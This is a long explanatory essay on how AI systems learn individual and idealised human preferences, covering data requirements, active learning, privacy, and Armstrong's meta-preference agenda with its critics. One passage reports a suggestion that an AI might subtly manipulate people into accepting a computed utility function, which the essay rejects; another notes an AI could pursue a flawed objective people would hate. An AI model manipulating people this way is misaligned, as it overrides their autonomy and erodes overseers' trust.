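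The number of weights in a model grows quickly when it includes interactions between features. Lena might care about a project's cost only if it is far from the school, and a plain weighted sum can't express that. Ten features form 45 pairs and 120 triples, so a model with a weight for each feature, pair and triple has 175 weights instead of 10. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) reports that a simple coding of the Moral Machine data produces more than 11,000 three-way interactions.

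The requirement falls sharply if only a few features matter to the person. When just *k* of the *d* weights differ from zero, Yao and colleagues show that the best guaranteed error is proportional to

*k* log(*d*/*k*) / *n*.

If Lena cares about 3 features out of 50, then *k* log(*d*/*k*) is about 8.4, compared with 50 in the general formula. Ignoring the constants, she would need to answer about a sixth as many questions. The logarithm accounts for the extra questions needed to find out which three features she cares about.

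Reaching that rate exactly could mean fitting a separate model to each of the 19,600 possible sets of three. Yao and colleagues get close to it with a standard shortcut that penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero. They tested it on comparisons between chatbot answers, using a language model that describes each answer by 2,048 features. Given 800 comparisons, the method kept about 4.5% of the features, and accuracy rose by at least 3%. Given 3,200 comparisons, it kept 7.5%, presumably because more data makes weaker influences detectable. However, these comparisons came from a pool of evaluators, and a different small set of features may matter to Lena.

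### Borrowing from other people

The council can ask Lena fewer questions if it starts from what it knows about her neighbours. Suppose residents on average pick the shelter over the lane half the time, with a standard deviation between residents of 15 points. Lena's 13 answers give an estimate of 70% for her, with a standard error of 13 points. If the software weights each source by its precision, its estimate is 62%, with a standard error of just under 10 points. Lena would have had to answer about 22 questions to reach that precision alone, so using her neighbours' data saves her about nine. But it also moves the estimate eight points away from the truth, and the shift would be larger for residents with more unusual views.

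*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) applies this idea to the weights in a moral model. It treats each person's weights as varying around their group's average and learns which weights tend to go together, so an answer about one feature also helps estimate the weights of others. The paper illustrates the method with 99 Danish visitors to the Moral Machine, who gave 1,287 answers in total.

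Several research groups proposed a stronger form of borrowing in 2025, including *LoRe* (2025) and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They write a person's utility for an option *x* as

*u*(*x*) = λ₁φ₁(*x*) + λ₂φ₂(*x*) + … + λ_Jφ_J(*x*).

The software learns the functions φ from many people's comparisons and uses the same functions for everyone, so only the weights λ differ from person to person. In the town, one shared function might score how much a project helps people without cars, and another how little it disturbs traffic. For a new resident, the software only has to estimate the weights, by ordinary logistic regression.

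Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than about six shared functions. A model that learned from one person alone needed 25 times as much data to do as well. But most of their users were simulated. In one dataset, language models played 84 people, each with two traits, such as a liking for short answers. The method suits people with such simple tastes. In a test with 28 human volunteers, the software learned from 15 comparisons per person and then produced personalised chatbot answers. The volunteers preferred these to standard answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

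Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, tested a similar model on 500 simulated people whose answers weren't used in training. With ten comparisons from a new person, the model predicted about 70% of that person's choices, and with 30 it adapted well. The training data had to record which answers came from the same person, because adapting the model to individuals brought no improvement when the researchers learned the shared features without that information.

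They also worked out how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error across the whole population. If *m* people give *n* answers each, and *m* is large, the limit is roughly

√(2*g*(*W*/*n* + *B*)/*m*).

*W* measures how much the error varies within one person's answers, *B* measures how much the average error varies between people, and *g* depends on how confident the designer wants to be. More answers per person shrink only the *W* term, so some uncertainty always remains with a fixed group of people. If *W* and *B* are equal and the council can collect 1,000 answers, asking 100 residents ten questions each gives a limit 2.3 times as large as asking 1,000 residents one question each. In practice, the council would also need a few dozen answers from each resident whose vote it wanted to predict, because a single answer can't determine six weights.

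### Choosing the next question

If Ruth has already put safety ahead of cost four times, a fifth question of the same kind adds little information. A comparison supplies at most one bit, and at most 0.29 bits if the software already gives one answer a 95% probability. Active learning uses the answers so far to choose the question expected to reveal the most. The better methods choose questions on which several plausible models of Ruth make confident but conflicting predictions. A predicted 50–50 answer isn't always a good reason to ask a question, because she may really be indifferent between the options.

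In Shenfeld and colleagues' simulations, 15 questions chosen by active learning did as well as more than 40 random ones. Their software had already learned the shared functions from other people. Without such a start, active learning can do worse than random selection, because an untrained model is poor at identifying useful questions. Fayazbakhsh and colleagues cite benchmarks, mostly from outside preference learning, in which random selection beat well-known active learning methods when there were no earlier answers and few questions could be asked.

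Active learning, which chooses each question based on earlier answers, can lose its advantage over random questions if a person's moral preferences change during questioning. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) compared two active methods with random questions on simulated people who answered up to 50 comparisons, some of whom changed their preferences partway through. With five features, the better active method recovered and overtook random questioning within about 20 comparisons, even after a complete change of preferences. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen earlier questions to refine an estimate of preferences that had since changed.

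Active learning's advantage also shrank when the software used the wrong kind of model. Some simulated people followed if-then rules, such as favouring any patient over 50 regardless of exact age, while the software fitted a weighted sum. In these cases, active learning did about as well as random questioning or worse when there were few features, and the better active method was only marginally ahead after 30 comparisons when there were many. Withholding from the software some of the features that the person used also reduced the advantage.

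Noise did less damage when it affected only the final answer, as when someone hesitates between two close options. The better active method kept its lead under that kind of noise, but lost most of it when the person's weights varied from one question to the next. Keswani and colleagues cite a study of kidney allocation in which people gave something other than their usual answer 10–18% of the time on some repeated comparisons. That figure alone doesn't show which kind of noise people have, but in the same study many participants' weights also shifted between daily sessions. A council could protect itself by including some randomly chosen questions, a few of which it had asked before.

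### Starting from a language model

A language model has learned from a lot of text how people's opinions tend to go together, so it might need less data from the person. *Large Language Models for Market Research* (Wang, 2024) examines this for conjoint analysis, in which customers choose between products with different features. Replacing customers' answers with a language model's doesn't reduce the data needed, because the model's answers are biased, but a statistical method that combines them with real answers can make them useful. The council would still have to survey some residents to find out how wrong the language model was about the town.

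Shenfeld and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between describing oneself to a language model and answering questions. In one dataset, participants had written their own instructions for how a chatbot should respond to them. Answers that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised ones 62% of the time. The researchers' own method won 77% of the time after five comparisons and 80% after ten. A self-description helped, but less than five comparisons did. Another language model judged the answers, rather than the participants themselves.

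Barreto and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten of a simulated person's choices and asked them to predict the next. Neither did better than chance. This is weaker evidence against language models than it looks, partly because the models date from 2024. The simulated people also liked or disliked things such as the number of adverbs in a text, in random combinations, so general knowledge of human tastes didn't help. Digital twins usually start from a person's survey or interview answers, which contain much more information than ten arbitrary choices.

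*Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys* suggests training a language model to conduct the interview, an idea that remains untested. Standard personality tests ask everyone the same questions because their designers assume that nothing is known about the respondent. The model would learn from sequences of existing questions and answers, ordered so that each person becomes recognisable as quickly as possible.

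### What more of the same data cannot show

All these savings in data apply only to random error, and collecting more clicks does not remove a consistent bias. Suppose Lena's clicks overstate her liking for the shelter by 15 points because the council's website shows the shelter first. With 13 clicks, her estimate has a typical total error of about 20 points. With 400 clicks the error is just over 15 points, and with a million it is 15.

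A large dataset can also lack the comparisons the designer needs. Suppose residents have compared shelters with lanes, and libraries with swimming pools, but have never compared a shelter or lane with a library or pool. Even a million such answers would not show whether they prefer a lane to a library, unless the designer assumes that the two have features in common. The error bound in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) includes a term for how well the comparisons connect the options, and the bound gets worse as that connection weakens. Yao and colleagues' formula has a similar limit, since it measures error only on the pairs that people compared.

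Serious choices are rare in everyday records. If one choice in a thousand is as important as closing the town's only clinic, a record of 400 choices has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one. The software therefore has to extrapolate from choices about bus shelters to choices about clinics. Lena may weigh cost heavily when she chooses between bus shelters and ignore it when lives are at stake, and her choices between shelters would not reveal this, however many were recorded.

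People facing an unfamiliar choice may not yet have a settled preference. Keswani and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people develop their preferences in new situations as they make decisions, so their first few choices can be a poor guide to later ones. A hospital would learn more about a patient's preferences for end-of-life care from a few carefully discussed cases than from years of the patient's shopping records, though the patient might still answer differently once they were actually ill.

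### Who is missing, and the cost in privacy

Passive data saves people from having to answer questions, but it covers some people much better than others. Bus-card records describe residents who already take the bus and leave out those who would take it if the stop had a shelter. Stanford's *Whose Preferences?*, a textbook chapter, imagines software that learns from scientists' reviews of conference papers. A professor with little teaching writes 800 words, while a reviewer who works 60-hour weeks writes 400 at midnight. The designer takes the longer review as a sign of thoroughness and collects more data from the professor. Collecting more from productive reviewers leaves out junior scientists, carers and people working in a second language.

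The gap can then widen, because groups that the software serves badly use it less and supply less data, which makes it serve them worse. In the chapter's illustrative model, a 10% initial advantage grows to 40% after 15 rounds. Average accuracy can hide the problem, since 95% overall may mean 98% for one group and 87% for another. Borrowing strength makes gaps in coverage more serious. If the software learned its shared functions without data from wheelchair users, it may have no function for step-free access. It then could not represent that concern, however many answers a wheelchair user gave.

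The chapter's remedy is stratified sampling, which sets a minimum number of people or questions for each group. The designer can still use active learning within a group, but needs more questions in total to reach the same average accuracy. The council would also have to know who belongs to which group, which means holding information about disability, language or income that residents may not want to share.

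Leaving out names gives respondents limited protection, because a long record of answers could still identify them. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can form 8,192 patterns, and 26 can form about 67 million. Real answers overlap and vary, so it would take more of them to single someone out. The proposed interviewer measures a question's value by how much the answer helps to identify the respondent, so the questions that reveal most about people's preferences also tend to reveal who they are.

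Stanford's chapter recommends combining data before sharing it, and using differential privacy, which adds random noise so that published results reveal little about whether any one person took part. The noise reduces accuracy somewhat, most of all for small groups. Splitting the model also gives partial protection. Barreto and colleagues note that a central computer can learn the shared features while each person's own device learns their weights. They suggest this because learning the weights takes little computing power, but it would also let Ruth keep her answers on her phone and send the council only a predicted vote. Some residents would still have to share the comparisons used to learn the features, and if only those least worried about privacy volunteered, the features would reflect those volunteers' concerns.

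## Adding preferences about preferences

Asking Ruth more questions would not settle how much her wish to be a cyclist should count against her habit of driving. Armstrong's agenda proposes a procedure for weighing the two.

### From mental models to a utility function

The procedure starts with partial preferences, each of which compares situations that differ in one respect. Examples are wishing to be rich rather than poor and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugger. Each partial preference has a weight that measures how strongly the person holds it relative to the others. Two people who behave identically can have different partial preferences, because the mental models that contain them are part of how a brain works.

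Armstrong would identify the pattern of activity in Ruth's brain that stands for a safe road by looking for patterns that predict how safe roads are. A rough match is good enough in ordinary life, because the things "safe" could mean, such as few accidents and slow traffic, mostly occur together. But an observer who searches through enough complicated patterns may find one that matches by luck.

People have only a few mental models in mind at any moment, so the software has to prompt them with questions. Armstrong restricts these questions to "one-step hypotheticals", which briefly describe a situation and leave the person in a normal state of mind. The software could say "Imagine that you and your family are in space", but it could not tell a long story that might sway the listener. He would give less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious,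 because familiar words may change meaning there.

Armstrong is careful about questions because asking about a preference can create it. *Beyond expert users* (2026) treats helping people form preferences as something assistants should do well. It tests AI shopping assistants on simulated customers who start with no opinion on many of a product's features and form opinions in response to what the assistant does. These customers are easier to help than real people, since one suitable action is enough for them to form an opinion and they never forget it, yet leading language models still failed to help them develop preferences. A shopper who discovers during a conversation that sleeve length matters to her may be glad of it, but applying Armstrong's method would require knowing whether she cared before the conversation started.

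Short questions can also miss how tastes depend on experience. Omar might want an apple today and expect to want another tomorrow, but by then be bored of apples and want an orange. In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, Armstrong calls this a known problem with one-step hypotheticals and a strong practical reason to assess preferences over time. A reader commenting on the same post suggests that many people have a strong meta-preference for being free to follow their "illegible whims", which is hard to model.

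Next, the software groups similar partial preferences and generalises them. Omar's fear of one alley might become a dislike of violence and theft in any situation, including ones he has never imagined. Armstrong first wrote that standard machine learning should be able to do this. Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, disagreed. Dai values the existence of positive conscious experiences but cannot tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains any, so a program could not extend that preference to every possible world by grouping similar cases. Armstrong replied that the difficulty lay in the earlier step of connecting concepts to the world, and agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do it.

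The software then has to turn comparisons into numbers. If Ruth's answers put the lane ahead of the shelter by 2 and the shelter ahead of the playground by 3, but the lane ahead of the playground by only 4, no set of utilities fits all three. A least-squares fit spreads the discrepancy evenly and gives gaps of 1.67, 2.67 and 4.33. Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning*, a 2019 worked example about a robot that sorts objects into bins, uses a formula with a similar effect. Where a direct comparison and a chain of comparisons disagree, the fitted value falls between them.

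Finally, the software puts the groups on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight and adds them up. Armstrong suggests either fixing the scale by a general principle or using the trade-offs that people make in their own mental models. He thinks contradictions are less serious than they look because some option usually serves both sides. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play violent online games. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that utility functions neglect values that may have no common measure. If Ruth finds it meaningless to ask how much money a friendship is worth, there is no exchange rate for the software to discover, so any rate it uses will come from the designer.

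### When a wish outweighs a habit

Omar has a free evening. On the common scale, scrolling through his phone has a weight of 3 and reading has a weight of 2, so scrolling comes out ahead in the sum. But he wishes he cared less about scrolling. If this meta-preference is strong enough to halve the weight of scrolling to 1.5, reading wins. If it cuts the weight by only a fifth, to 2.4, scrolling still wins. Reading wins only when the cut is more than a third.

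Armstrong wants strong preferences to be able to outweigh a weakly held meta-preference in this way. In his example, a vague desire to conform to some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

There can be further levels. Omar might also dislike the idea of policing his own leisure, and this could weaken his wish to scroll less by 60%. The software has to apply this higher preference first, which reduces the wish from a 50% cut to a 20% cut, too small to change the decision. Armstrong requires each meta-preference to refer only to preferences below it, so that the software can always start at the top and work down. Some readers of his work doubt that most people have more than two levels. They suspect that people settle the conflicts they notice between their values by feeling and by what their friends think.

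The effect of a meta-preference also depends on what the person can choose. If Omar can divide two hours between the activities, and each becomes less rewarding the longer he does it, even the weak version matters. Suppose the value of an evening is *w*√*s* + 2√*r*, where *w* is the weight of scrolling and *s* and *r* are the minutes he spends scrolling and reading. The best division is then in proportion to the squares of the weights:

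| Meta-preference | Weight of scrolling | If he must pick one | If he divides 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Scrolling | 83 scrolling, 37 reading |
| Cuts scrolling by a fifth | 2.4 | Scrolling | 71 scrolling, 49 reading |
| Halves scrolling | 1.5 | Reading | 43 scrolling, 77 reading |

The toy model applies a meta-preference by subtracting a fixed amount from a weight instead of a percentage of it. Subtracting 1.5 from Omar's weight of 3 has the same result as halving it. But if he disapproved just as much of a minor pleasure with a weight of 1, halving would leave a weight of 0.5, while subtraction would remove it entirely. The agenda specifies only that meta-preferences increase or decrease the weights below them, so whoever writes the software has to decide whether a minor pleasure should keep any weight when the person disapproves of it.

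### Who the person wants to be, and how to do the sums

Armstrong treats some preferences as being about the person's own identity. For example, he himself wants to understand how black holes work, and wouldn't be satisfied if only a physicist did. Simply adding up scores may not work for such preferences. If Ruth wants to be both a good mother and a good engineer, a sum treats scores of 9 and 1 as equal to scores of 5 and 5, but she might feel that with a 1 she has failed at something essential.

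Armstrong therefore suggests combining some identity preferences with a smooth minimum, which stays close to the lowest score. One common version is

−ln(exp(−*u*) + exp(−*v*)).

It gives about 1.0 for scores of 9 and 1, and about 4.3 for 5 and 5. A meta-preference can't weaken a preference here by shrinking its score, because a low score counts for more. Armstrong would change the starting point of the scale instead. Adding 3 to Ruth's engineering score makes it the lowest score less often, so engineering matters less. He is also less willing to let meta-preferences delete identity preferences, because those preferences are part of who the person is even when the person disapproves of them.

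Other meta-preferences concern the method of synthesis. Philosophers, for example, might want higher-level preferences to count for more. In the toy model, the robot gives slightly different answers when someone rephrases a question, and it may want the software to give consistent answers more weight by subtracting each preference's standard deviation from its weight. If Omar's answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 for scrolling and 0.1 for reading, his original weights would become 1.8 and 1.9, and he would read. However, the toy model blends this new result with the standard one, so the designer has to give the standard method a weight too. With an equal blend, Omar's weights would be 2.4 and 1.95, and he would scroll.

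Armstrong allows preferences about the method only if they don't dictate the result. "Give simple preferences extra weight" is allowed, but "make the final utility function simple" is not. He worries that real values would be lost for the sake of elegance. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, he rejects reflective equilibrium for this reason. Reflective equilibrium is a state in which a person has revised their preferences and meta-preferences until they all agree, and very simple preferences reach it easily. He argues that if many different minds would end up with the same preferences, the process must discard much of what made them different.

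### Two ways of giving ideals more power

In Armstrong's earlier post, *Learning (meta-)preferences* (2016), higher-level preferences always override lower-level ones. The post modelled what a person's behaviour reveals as a true reward plus a bias, where something counts as a bias only if the person would call it one at some level. Under that rule, even a faint wish to scroll less decides the matter if Omar holds it at the highest level. Armstrong already saw this as a drawback, because a desire to avoid procrastination is good unless it reduces imagination too much, but he did not yet know how to weigh one against the other.

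The post's best example of why further levels could matter starts with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. He supposedly ordered apple pie when the choice was apple or blueberry, then switched to blueberry on hearing that there was also cherry. Most people would like to avoid choosing like that. But a dinner guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake so as not to seem greedy follows the same pattern. Offered a medium and a small slice, she takes the small one, but if the host adds a large slice, she switches to the medium one. Her behaviour is sensible, so she needs a meta-meta-preference that protects it from her general preference for consistent choices. If her preferences are weighted, she might not need the extra level, since her dislike of seeming greedy could outweigh her preference for consistency.

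June Ku's MetaEthical.AI gives ideals even more authority. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. The program first finds the decision algorithm each brain carries out, favouring one that matches the brain's causal structure, compresses its behaviour well and makes it look reasonably rational. The algorithm includes standards for deciding what to value. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019) describes the next stage, in which the program simulates every way the person could continue and combines the utility functions of those future selves. A future self counts for more if it is likely, if its decisions satisfy the person's own standards, and if its values have not changed for unrelated reasons.

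Armstrong's method would measure how strongly Omar disapproves of scrolling now. Ku's would consider possible future Omars, giving a lot of weight to one who gave up scrolling because it failed his own standards, and little to one who lost the habit after breaking his phone. A reader objected that what looks like bias in one person may be a matter of taste in another, and that distortions are much of what makes someone unique. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher standards, and that those standards can differ from person to person. This definition is clear, but applying it requires identifying those standards in a brain, which is difficult.

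The two proposals also differ over people who don't want their moral views to change. In a discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku says conscious desires matter little unless they are endorsed by the standards people implicitly appeal to. Armstrong would count the wish to stay the same as a meta-preference like any other. His approach is safer for people whose stated wishes are sincere and considered, but Ku's better protects people from wishes they hold mainly to fit in.

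Ku has written the proposal as a computer program, which is unusually precise for a theory in ethics. Ku says that all of it should be computable in principle, except for one measure of complexity that an approximation could replace. But the running time would be astronomical, and nobody can yet run the program to see what it would recommend for Omar. Only about 42% of the procedures had automated tests, and those were mostly the easier ones.

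### Measuring what people want to want

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) used a simpler measurement in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers trained models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from people's reactions to the other 42. They then recommended one of the ten to each of 6,488 new participants, choosing it by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference or at random.

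For 2,504 participants in the first two groups, the two models would have picked different articles. Their answers show what each kind of recommendation gained and lost:

| Measure | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterwards (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
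| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The experiment supports the idea that meta-preferences contain information that clicks lack. It doesn't show that following meta-preferences is better overall, since people enjoyed the ideal recommendations less. Users might also leave a service that always recommended personal finance over celebrity scandal. The experiment couldn't test this, because each person received only one article and had to read it, whether or not they had chosen it.

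The training data also allow a rough test of Armstrong's weighted sum. Among the 448 people for whom the models would have made different recommendations, switching from the "actual" article to the "ideal" one lowered the average actual rating by 4.4 points out of 100 and raised the average ideal rating by 14.8. A weighted sum of the two averages would therefore favour the ideal article unless the actual rating had more than 3.3 times the weight of the ideal one. The trade-off may favour the meta-preference more than usual here, because Khambatta and colleagues picked the ten articles partly for the size of the conflict they caused.

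Both models' predictions for individuals were off by about 25 points on average, and the article they ranked first was among a person's true top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% by chance. Personalising the recommendations raised people's actual ratings by 6.6 points over giving everyone the most popular article, but raised their ideal ratings by only 3.2. The smaller gain may be because people's ideals are more alike than their tastes, or because the question about ideals partly measured what people think they are supposed to read. Armstrong's method needs to separate a wish that Omar holds from one he has merely learned to repeat, and a rating out of 100 doesn't distinguish the two.

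Two studies from 2026 asked people to design their own feeds. One of them, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared news feeds that young adults had arranged for themselves with a feed that maximised engagement. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than random orderings did. They said they preferred high-quality sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. This conflict between stated and revealed preferences was much sharper than the one Milli and colleagues found on Twitter.

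*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested whether an interview could elicit preferences that people had left out of their own written instructions. It could, and participants overwhelmingly approved the longer lists, but they didn't prefer the resulting feeds. One participant said the ordinary feed seemed to have listened, while the interview feed had not "at all". The interview had collected preferences but not how much each one mattered. Writing a short request makes people prioritize, whereas an interview may produce 170 words about the inner workings of fashion houses from someone who mostly wanted new places and ideas. The researchers have since added a step in which people rank their priorities. The result is discouraging for Armstrong's agenda, because everything after the first step depends on the weights.

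### Bad ideals and early commitments

Dai's main objection is that many people have terrible meta-preferences. Someone might want to care less about foreigners, or to believe whatever a religious leader says. Under Armstrong's scheme, such wishes would help determine that person's final values. Dai would worry less about a careful moral philosopher, but thinks the AI would have to learn how to do philosophy to learn such a person's meta-preferences, and nobody knows how to teach it that.

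Armstrong accepts part of this. His method removes errors of fact, so if Omar wants to date somebody only because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected, the software keeps the wish for happiness and respect and steers him away from the date. The method does not remove cruelty, so a bigoted person's utility function will be bigoted. Armstrong said he would give more weight to ordinary preferences where the meta-preferences about them are bad. But somebody has to decide which meta-preferences are bad, and if the designer does, the result no longer depends only on the person's own values.

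Dai also fears locking in people's values too early. If people haven't yet discovered some moral truth, a powerful machine that fixes today's preferences and pursues them could prevent anyone from acting on it. Dai argues that without a race to build powerful AI, no one would need such a scheme before understanding philosophical reasoning much better. Armstrong replied that he finds moral realism less coherent the more he works on the subject, but would defer to anyone who could clearly define a moral theory and give compelling reasons to follow it.

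Their disagreement depends partly on Armstrong's prediction that human preferences will soon become fixed in any case, as people gain more control over their own minds. He therefore wants to choose a good form for them first. If he is wrong, his scheme would cause the lock-in it was supposed to manage. He admits that many people see moral growth as part of who they are, and that his method has no good way of preserving it. He says a slider that made someone gradually less selfish would feel like cheating, because everyone would already know where it would stop.

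### Too much designed by hand

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, objects to how much structure Armstrong specifies in advance. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), he compares the agenda to early work on image recognition, in which researchers spent years designing features and reasoning steps that humans could understand. Much larger models with far fewer designed parts later did better. He also compares the agenda to drawing a dam before learning how water, steel and concrete behave.

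He particularly distrusts the meta-preference step because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them. He thinks the scheme needs that step because it relies on many separate questions and never builds a single model of the person that could keep the answers consistent.

In the discussion that followed, a reader argued that the real issue was generalisation, which all of machine learning has to solve anyway. A system could find every reasonable way of extending someone's values, construct cases where these disagree, and ask the person about those cases. Steiner replied that a program that has learned to write 0 to 20 in binary has never needed more than five digits, but 33 takes six, and getting better at familiar numbers won't necessarily teach the program to use a sixth digit. Likewise, people can agree on all everyday cases but give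 very different answers about utopias. Those answers may also be careless or contradictory, in which case asking more questions would only produce more bad answers.

Armstrong is willing to believe that general methods could learn how people model one another, given suitable data, but he says this wouldn't settle the preferences that people don't yet have. For example, the council might use a large model to identify very accurately where Ruth's wishes conflict, but this wouldn't give it a reason to favour one of them. Steiner's criticism therefore seems stronger against the early steps, where the software finds and groups preferences, than against the later rules for combining them. Some of those rules are normative assumptions, which somebody has to choose however large the model is.

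### Preferences that attack themselves

Some preferences refer to themselves. "I want a simple moral system" is itself simple, so it would strengthen itself, while "I want complexity in my values" is also simple and would therefore undermine itself. Armstrong's ordering avoids most such loops by forbidding any meta-preference to refer to its own level, but it misrepresents people who really do have self-referential preferences.

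Weights can resolve some of the loops. For example, suppose the preference "halve the weight of every simple preference" applies to itself. If it cuts other weights by a fraction *c*, it keeps only 1 − *c* of its own force, so *c* = 0.5(1 − *c*), which gives *c* = 1/3. Applying the rule repeatedly gives cuts of 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and so on, which converge to 1/3. But the rule "ignore every simple preference" cancels itself, which removes the cancellation and restores it, so repeated application keeps switching it between full force and none.

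Armstrong thinks formal paradoxes of this kind are probably solvable. He worries more about people who reject values just because somebody has imposed them. If the software told Ruth that it had calculated what she really wants, she might sincerely reject the result, whatever it was. Almost everyone reacts this way to some degree. *Models of preferences in distant situations* describes a related case, in which a person's present meta-preferences bind them later in circumstances they had misjudged, and they end up railing against their past self.

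One possible reply is to have the software propose a first version that Ruth helps to refine. Armstrong also suggests that if the result is known to be fairly safe, the AI might subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A reader asked why people shouldn't be free to object and change the result, and pointed out that they would trust the AI less if they discovered the manipulation. The reader has the better argument, because Ruth's objection to having her values computed is also a preference, and a method that is supposed to respect all preferences can't treat this one as an obstacle.

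### Whether a rough version would be safe enough

The full construction involves millions of answers that nobody will ever give, so any real system could only approximate it. Armstrong claims that even a poor approximation would avoid terrible outcomes. For example, anyone can see that people would not endorse a world of total loneliness in which an AI had ended all close relationships because they are sometimes painful. A very intelligent AI could see this too, so its estimate of their preferences would rank that world low.

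A small calculation supports part of the claim. Suppose Omar divides his two hours between reading, scrolling and seeing friends, with weights of 2, 1.5 and 1 and the same square-root formula as before. If the software overestimates the first weight by 10% and underestimates the other two by 10%, he loses only 0.5% of the best possible value by following its advice. If it leaves out friends completely, he never sees them and loses 7%. The 7% figure depends on the formula. If we replace the square roots with logarithms, spending no time with friends becomes infinitely bad, so the loss has no limit. In this example, moderate errors in the weights do little harm, but the harm from an omission depends on how important the missing thing is.

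Armstrong's defence is that his method includes all of a person's preferences, including very general ones such as not killing everyone, so it is unlikely to leave out a disaster that anyone would recognise. This is reasonable for obvious disasters. But the AI's intelligence helps only if the AI is trying to follow the definition of the person's preferences and uses its intelligence to work out what that definition implies. Armstrong confirmed that he had this arrangement in mind when a reader pressed him. An AI given a finished but flawed utility function could understand that people would hate the result and still pursue it.

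The toy model shows how errors can arise even without approximation. The robot dislikes seeing an object move one step to the right along a conveyor belt, but for blue objects it has no preference between the belt and the floor. The method handles missing comparisons by giving both categories the same average value. If the floor is worth 0, the belt has four squares and each step costs 1, the squares are worth 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The resulting utility function values a blue object at the start of the belt more than one on the floor, although none of the robot's expressed preferences imply this. Armstrong noticed the error because he knew from common sense that none of the values should be positive, but nobody could check every value that way in a utility function built from millions of answers.

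In the toy model, a meta-preference then repairs the damage. The robot thinks that only preferences about the bins should matter, which removes all the values for the belt. Later, strange objects start arriving, some of them alive or glowing, and the robot can press a button to keep them out. If it still had the belt values, a cautious robot might press the button in case the objects count as things it shouldn't let pass. Now it has no reason to, because it can ignore the objects without losing anything it values. This does no harm in a sorting room, but a preference for tidiness has removed the robot's only reason to be cautious about things it doesn't understand.

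Armstrong considers such unfamiliar situations the hardest part. He told the Future of Life Institute that contradictory, changeable and manipulable values are relatively easy to deal with, but that values people have never formed are not. When an elected leader starts to behave like a dictator, for example, citizens may be unsure whether to resist as they would a tyranny or wait for the next election, because they have never considered that exact case. He advises avoiding futures in which people's moral categories break down, and having humans or an AI check the finished utility function against a few general criteria. His claim about rough approximations is therefore most convincing for situations close to ordinary life, where people could also notice and correct a mistake.

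## Keeping the model current as people change

Omar used to pick the shelter over the lane eight times in ten, and this week he picked the lane. He may have changed his mind, or he may find the choice close and have answered differently by chance. The council's software may also have changed his preference by filling his newsletter with cheerful stories about cycling. The software should update its model if he changed his mind and ignore a chance answer, but it is much less clear what it should do with a preference it produced itself.

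Preferences change for many ordinary reasons, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects examples from psychology and economics. Hunger affects how impatient people are. Older people tend to care more about close relationships, and adolescents more about novelty and approval. After making a choice, people often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if they had no strong preference to begin with.

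Some preference reversals are predictable. People often plan to wait for a larger reward while both rewards are far off, then take the smaller one when it becomes available. So Omar can prefer reading to scrolling for every evening next week and still scroll tonight. Software that used only his latest choice would wrongly record this as a change of mind.

### Asking the same question again

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports the kidney study behind the earlier figure of 10–18% for changed answers. Participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognise them. The researchers analysed two groups, of 19 and 52 people, in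 which everyone had given at least 300 answers.

Stability here is the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match their own most common answer. It can't fall below 50%, and someone who answered a pair 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average. In the larger group, stability was at least 99% for the three pairs with an obvious answer and 86–88% for the three contested ones. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, two of their answers picked at random agree only 76% of the time, which matters for judging how accurate a model of that person is.

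Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. On one contested pair, participants averaged 13.7 seconds on answers that departed from their usual one and 9.1 seconds on the others. When asked to confirm a choice, they went back less than 2% of the time. Answers to the contested pairs varied most when the person's estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores. A person who is nearly indifferent can switch between patients without any change in their preferences. But a designer can't simply discard these answers, because borderline cases are the most informative, as with the engineer's footbridge.

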